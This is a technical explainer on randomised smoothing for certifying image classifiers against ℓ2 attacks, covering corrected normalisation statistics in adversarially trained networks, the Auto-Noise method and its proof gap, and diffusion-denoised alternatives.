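Vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks usually have layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance across the channels at each position of a single image. It stores no statistics from training and does not depend on the other images in the batch, so it avoids outdated statistics and hostile batches. But like group normalisation, it cannot correct each channel separately. If an adversarially trained network with layer normalisation loses accuracy in noise, outdated statistics are not the cause, and test-time normalisation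 cannot restore the lost accuracy.

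## Using corrected models to certify predictions

Recomputing an adversarially trained network's normalisation statistics makes it accurate enough on noisy images to support provable guarantees against small ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet, the best network corrected this way certifies fewer images than a noise-trained one at small radii and slightly more at large ones. However, the guarantees apply to a vote over many noisy copies of an image, whereas users would still rely on the original network's single prediction. The highest published figures also depend on a step that lacks a valid proof. The theory dates from 2019, the main measurements from 2021 and 2022, and the newest alternatives from 2025.

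### From accuracy in noise to a guarantee

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. For each image, g returns the class that f most often assigns to copies of the image with Gaussian noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change g's answer. Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every altered image within an ℓ2 distance of

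$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No attack shorter than R, known or unknown, can change g's prediction. For scale, a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel value by 255 brightness steps or a thousand values by 8 steps each.

For two classes, the proof starts from the worst classifier that still assigns a share p_A of the noisy copies of x to class A. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to the attack δ, and σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. On noisy copies of the attacked image x + δ, it chooses class A with probability

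$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the half-space model, the probability of class A under noise after the input shifts by δ stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. The model assumes a flat boundary, which is the worst case here, so the guarantee holds whatever shape the real boundary has.

A large certified radius requires f to correctly classify nearly all noisy copies of an image. An adversarially trained ImageNet network with stored statistics scores below 1% at σ = 0.5, so it can certify almost nothing at that noise level.

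Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then classify another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to one minus that bound, and the procedure abstains if the bound is one half or less. Certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds.

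The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.81σ, or about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. (A summary table in the paper lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, which this limit rules out.)

### How to certify a corrected network

In randomised smoothing, the user chooses σ, so the normalisation statistics can be ready beforehand. The method of Nandy and colleagues, which they call certification through adaptation, works as follows:

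1. Take a large, varied set of clean images and add Gaussian noise at the chosen σ.
2. Copy the network and pass the noisy images through the copy, replacing its stored statistics completely (ρ = 1).
3. Freeze the copy, which becomes the base classifier.
4. Classify 100,000 noisy copies of the test image at the same σ, and calculate R.

The normalisation statistics can be computed from training images instead of a batch of test images, which avoids the problems with small, unbalanced and hostile batches. On CIFAR-10, Nandy and colleagues got almost the same certified accuracy with statistics from either source. Training images are safer because an attacker may control some of the test images.

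The network copy must be frozen because the confidence bound assumes independent labels. If the network recomputed its statistics on a batch of noisy versions of the test image, each version's label would depend on the others. Such a batch would also contain only one class. The published algorithm repeats the first three steps for every test image, but one frozen copy per noise level is enough. Using a single copy also ensures that a clean image and its attacked version are given to the same classifier, as the theorem requires.

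### Results at a fixed noise level

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the percentage of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table gives this percentage for 500 ImageNet images at σ = 0.5. The noise-trained network uses its stored statistics, which already suit this noise level.

| Certified radius | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255, corrected | ℓ2, ε = 3, corrected | Noise-trained |
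|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 68.2 |
| 0.5 | 39.4 | 43.0 | 54.4 |
| 1.0 | 31.4 | 36.4 | 38.8 |
| 1.25 | 27.6 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 | 23.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |
| 1.75 | 18.2 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The noise-trained network is 18 points ahead of the ℓ2-trained one at radius 0, but falls behind between 1.25 and 1.5. At 1.75, the ℓ2-trained network certifies 54% of the images it certifies at radius 0, compared with 34% for the noise-trained network. To certify an image at that radius, a network must classify at least 99.9% of its noisy copies correctly. The ℓ2-trained network therefore recognises fewer images in noise, but is extremely consistent on many of those it recognises. Its lead at 1.75 is only 18 of the 500 images, so the two networks may be about equal there.

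The scores at small radii depend on how one estimates p_B. For the same noise-trained network at radius 0, Cohen and colleagues report 57%, while Nandy and colleagues report 68.2%. This is likely because Nandy and colleagues bound p_B separately, which lets them certify an image even when its most common class gets less than half the votes. At radius 1.0 the two papers nearly agree, with 37% and 38.8%.

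On CIFAR-10, Nandy and colleagues also varied the ℓ2 attack radius used in training. The next table shows certified accuracy in per cent at σ = 0.5. Their appendix mislabels these results as "ImageNet". The last column is the average certified radius (ACR), the mean of R over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. SmoothAdv, from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), combines noise with adversarial training against the smoothed classifier.

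| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5, corrected | 63.8 | 33.8 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0.386 |
| ℓ2, ε = 1, corrected | 66.1 | 46.2 | 26.9 | 5.4 | 0.582 |
| ℓ2, ε = 1.5, corrected | 63.7 | 49.2 | 34.5 | 13.0 | 0.687 |
| ℓ2, ε = 3, corrected | 53.8 | 45.6 | 37.4 | 23.7 | 0.721 |
| Noise-trained | 62.1 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 3.4 | 0.494 |
| SmoothAdv, best version | 57.6 | 47.7 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 0.733 |

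Training against larger attacks lowers certified accuracy at radius 0 but raises it greatly at larger radii. With ε = 3, the corrected network nearly matches SmoothAdv, although its training included no Gaussian noise. Without the correction, its ACR is only 0.367. Nandy and colleagues also found that networks trained without early stopping are less robust to attacks and certify fewer images, especially at large radii.

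### The original network has no guarantee

Nandy and colleagues propose taking the predicted label from the original network, with its stored statistics, and using the corrected copy only to certify that label. They say certification therefore leaves the network's clean accuracy and resistance to attack unchanged, and that a single classifier offers both kinds of robustness.

The theorem guarantees that g assigns the same label to x and x + δ, but it does not cover the original network's label for x + δ. Changing the original network's label for one attacked image would not alter p_A, p_B or R, because a single image has zero probability under Gaussian noise. An attacker could therefore fool the original network with a change well inside the certified radius while g still classifies the image correctly. The ℓ2-trained networks probably resist many such attacks because they were trained against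 them, but this robustness is empirical and not proven.

One remedy is to use g's answer instead. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, this would reduce the ℓ2-trained network's clean accuracy from 59.8% to about 50%. Using g also requires many passes through the network per prediction, though far fewer than certification. In Cohen and colleagues' tests at σ = 0.25, predicting from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. The procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

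Another option is to return the original network's label only when g agrees, and otherwise give no answer. If g is right about the clean image, it is also right about all attacked versions within R, so the combined system cannot return a wrong label for any of them. An attacker could still force it to give no answer.

### Choosing a noise level for each image

No single noise level σ suits every image, because a small σ limits the certified radius and a large one makes more images unrecognisable. A large σ also harms accuracy unevenly across classes. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) cites earlier work in which accuracy on CIFAR-10's cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.

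Nandy and colleagues therefore developed Auto-Noise, which chooses σ separately for each image from eight levels between 0.12 and 1. It estimates the certified radius at each level from 1,000 noisy copies, picks the level with the largest radius, and certifies the image at that level with 100,000 new copies. The search adds only 8% to the number of copies. The table shows average certified radii with and without Auto-Noise.

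| Dataset | Training | σ = 0.5, stored | σ = 0.5, corrected | Auto-Noise, stored | Auto-Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | – | 0.609 | 0.169 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, ε = 3 | – | 0.711 | 0.261 | 1.148 |
| ImageNet | Noise-trained | 0.811 | – | 0.880 | 1.095 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 12/255 | 0.154 | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 3 | 0.367 | 0.721 | 0.702 | 1.102 |
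| CIFAR-10 | Noise-trained | 0.494 | – | 0.821 | 0.695 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 0.733 | – | 0.965 | 0.908 |

Correcting the statistics helps every adversarially trained network in the table, but worsens both CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise. On ImageNet, the noise-trained network gains mostly at large radii, which need more noise than its stored statistics work for. Its certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rises from 2.6% to 20.2%. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network's certified accuracy falls from 7.0% to 1.7% at radius 2.0 and from 36.0% to 31.2% at radius 1.0. Nandy and colleagues do not explain the difference.

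Average certified radius is also a poor way to rank classifiers. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average, and that the average is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy images. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat", for example, is right on 10% of the test images. Because it never changes its answer, it certifies each cat image to a radius of 11.4 with σ = 3 and 100,000 noise samples per image. Its average certified radius is 1.14, higher than any CIFAR-10 score in the table.

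Something similar may have inflated the scores of some uncorrected networks. With Auto-Noise and stored statistics, the CIFAR-10 network trained with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 10.2% at radius 1.5, 9.5% at 2.0 and 8.5% at 2.5. Each class makes up exactly 10% of the test set, so a network that gave nearly every very noisy image the same label would produce such a plateau. Auto-Noise would favour that behaviour because it maximises the radius regardless of whether the label is correct. Súkeník and colleagues criticise an earlier method for the same weakness.

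### Why Auto-Noise breaks the proof

A more serious problem is that Cohen and colleagues' proof requires the same σ for the clean and the attacked image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also points out that both predictions must come from the same smoothed classifier with the same noise distribution. Auto-Noise may choose σ = 0.75 for a clean image and σ = 0.67 for its attacked version, and the certificate at 0.75 does not cover the prediction at 0.67. In a corrected network, the two predictions also use different normalisation statistics.

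Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much σ can vary before p_A alone can no longer certify anything. For p_A between 0.9 and 0.99993, the smaller σ must be at least 94.5% to 97.3% of the larger one on CIFAR-10, and 99.3% to 99.7% on ImageNet. The closest two levels in Auto-Noise are 0.67 and 0.75, a ratio of 89%, which is below the limits for both datasets. If an attack can shift the chosen σ by even one level, the published radius is unproven.

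The limits are so strict because Gaussian noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length. On a 224 × 224 image, the length is about 260 at σ = 0.67 and 291 at σ = 0.75, and it varies by only about half a unit either way. A classifier could in principle tell the two levels apart by length alone and answer differently at each, so high accuracy at one level does not guarantee any accuracy at the other.

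Their counterexample to a similar method needs only two dimensions. A classifier assigns points within distance 1 of the centre to class 1 and all others to class 0. For a point 50 away from the centre, the method can choose a very large σ and certify class 0 to a radius far above 50. For the centre, it can choose a small σ and return class 1, although the centre lies inside the certified region. Auto-Noise never goes above σ = 1, so it cannot fail in quite this way, but its proof has the same gap. Its radii, including the averages of 1.148 and 1.102, are best read as estimates. The gap does not affect the results at a fixed σ = 0.5.

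Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) close this gap in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. They prove that σ may differ between images as long as it is constant throughout the certified region around each one. One smoothed classifier chooses σ and certifies how far that choice holds, and a second classifies the image with the chosen σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two certificates' chances of error add up. This takes about 60% more computation at inference than ordinary smoothing. The first classifier can also send different images to different networks, so the approach could in principle cover copies of a network with different normalisation statistics.

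### Removing the noise before classification

Denoised smoothing removes the noise instead of adapting the network to it. It passes each noisy copy through a denoiser and then through an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier. The denoiser can be a diffusion model, an image generator trained to predict the noise in an image. In that case, the method uses the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ and subtracts the predicted noise in a single step.

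Because a diffusion model removes the noise first, the classifier never has to handle heavy noise and can be much more accurate on clean images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.8% for the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50. However, every noisy copy must also pass through the large diffusion model, whereas a corrected network needs no second model.

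Denoising introduces a mismatch of its own. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image equals

$$x+\sigma\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$$

where ε is the true noise before scaling by σ and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised versions moved further from the originals as σ increased. Hedayatnia and colleagues reduce the harm by adversarial training, but their attack searches for the noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify. They report the highest certified accuracy to date on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

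Sun, Mao and Vechev also use diffusion denoising, with a different σ for each image. They report ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, apparently over earlier methods. Nandy and colleagues, who last revised their paper in July 2022, base their claim to the best CIFAR-10 results on average certified radius with Auto-Noise. They do not compare against any denoising method, so their results do not show that correcting an adversarially trained network certifies more images than denoising the images first.
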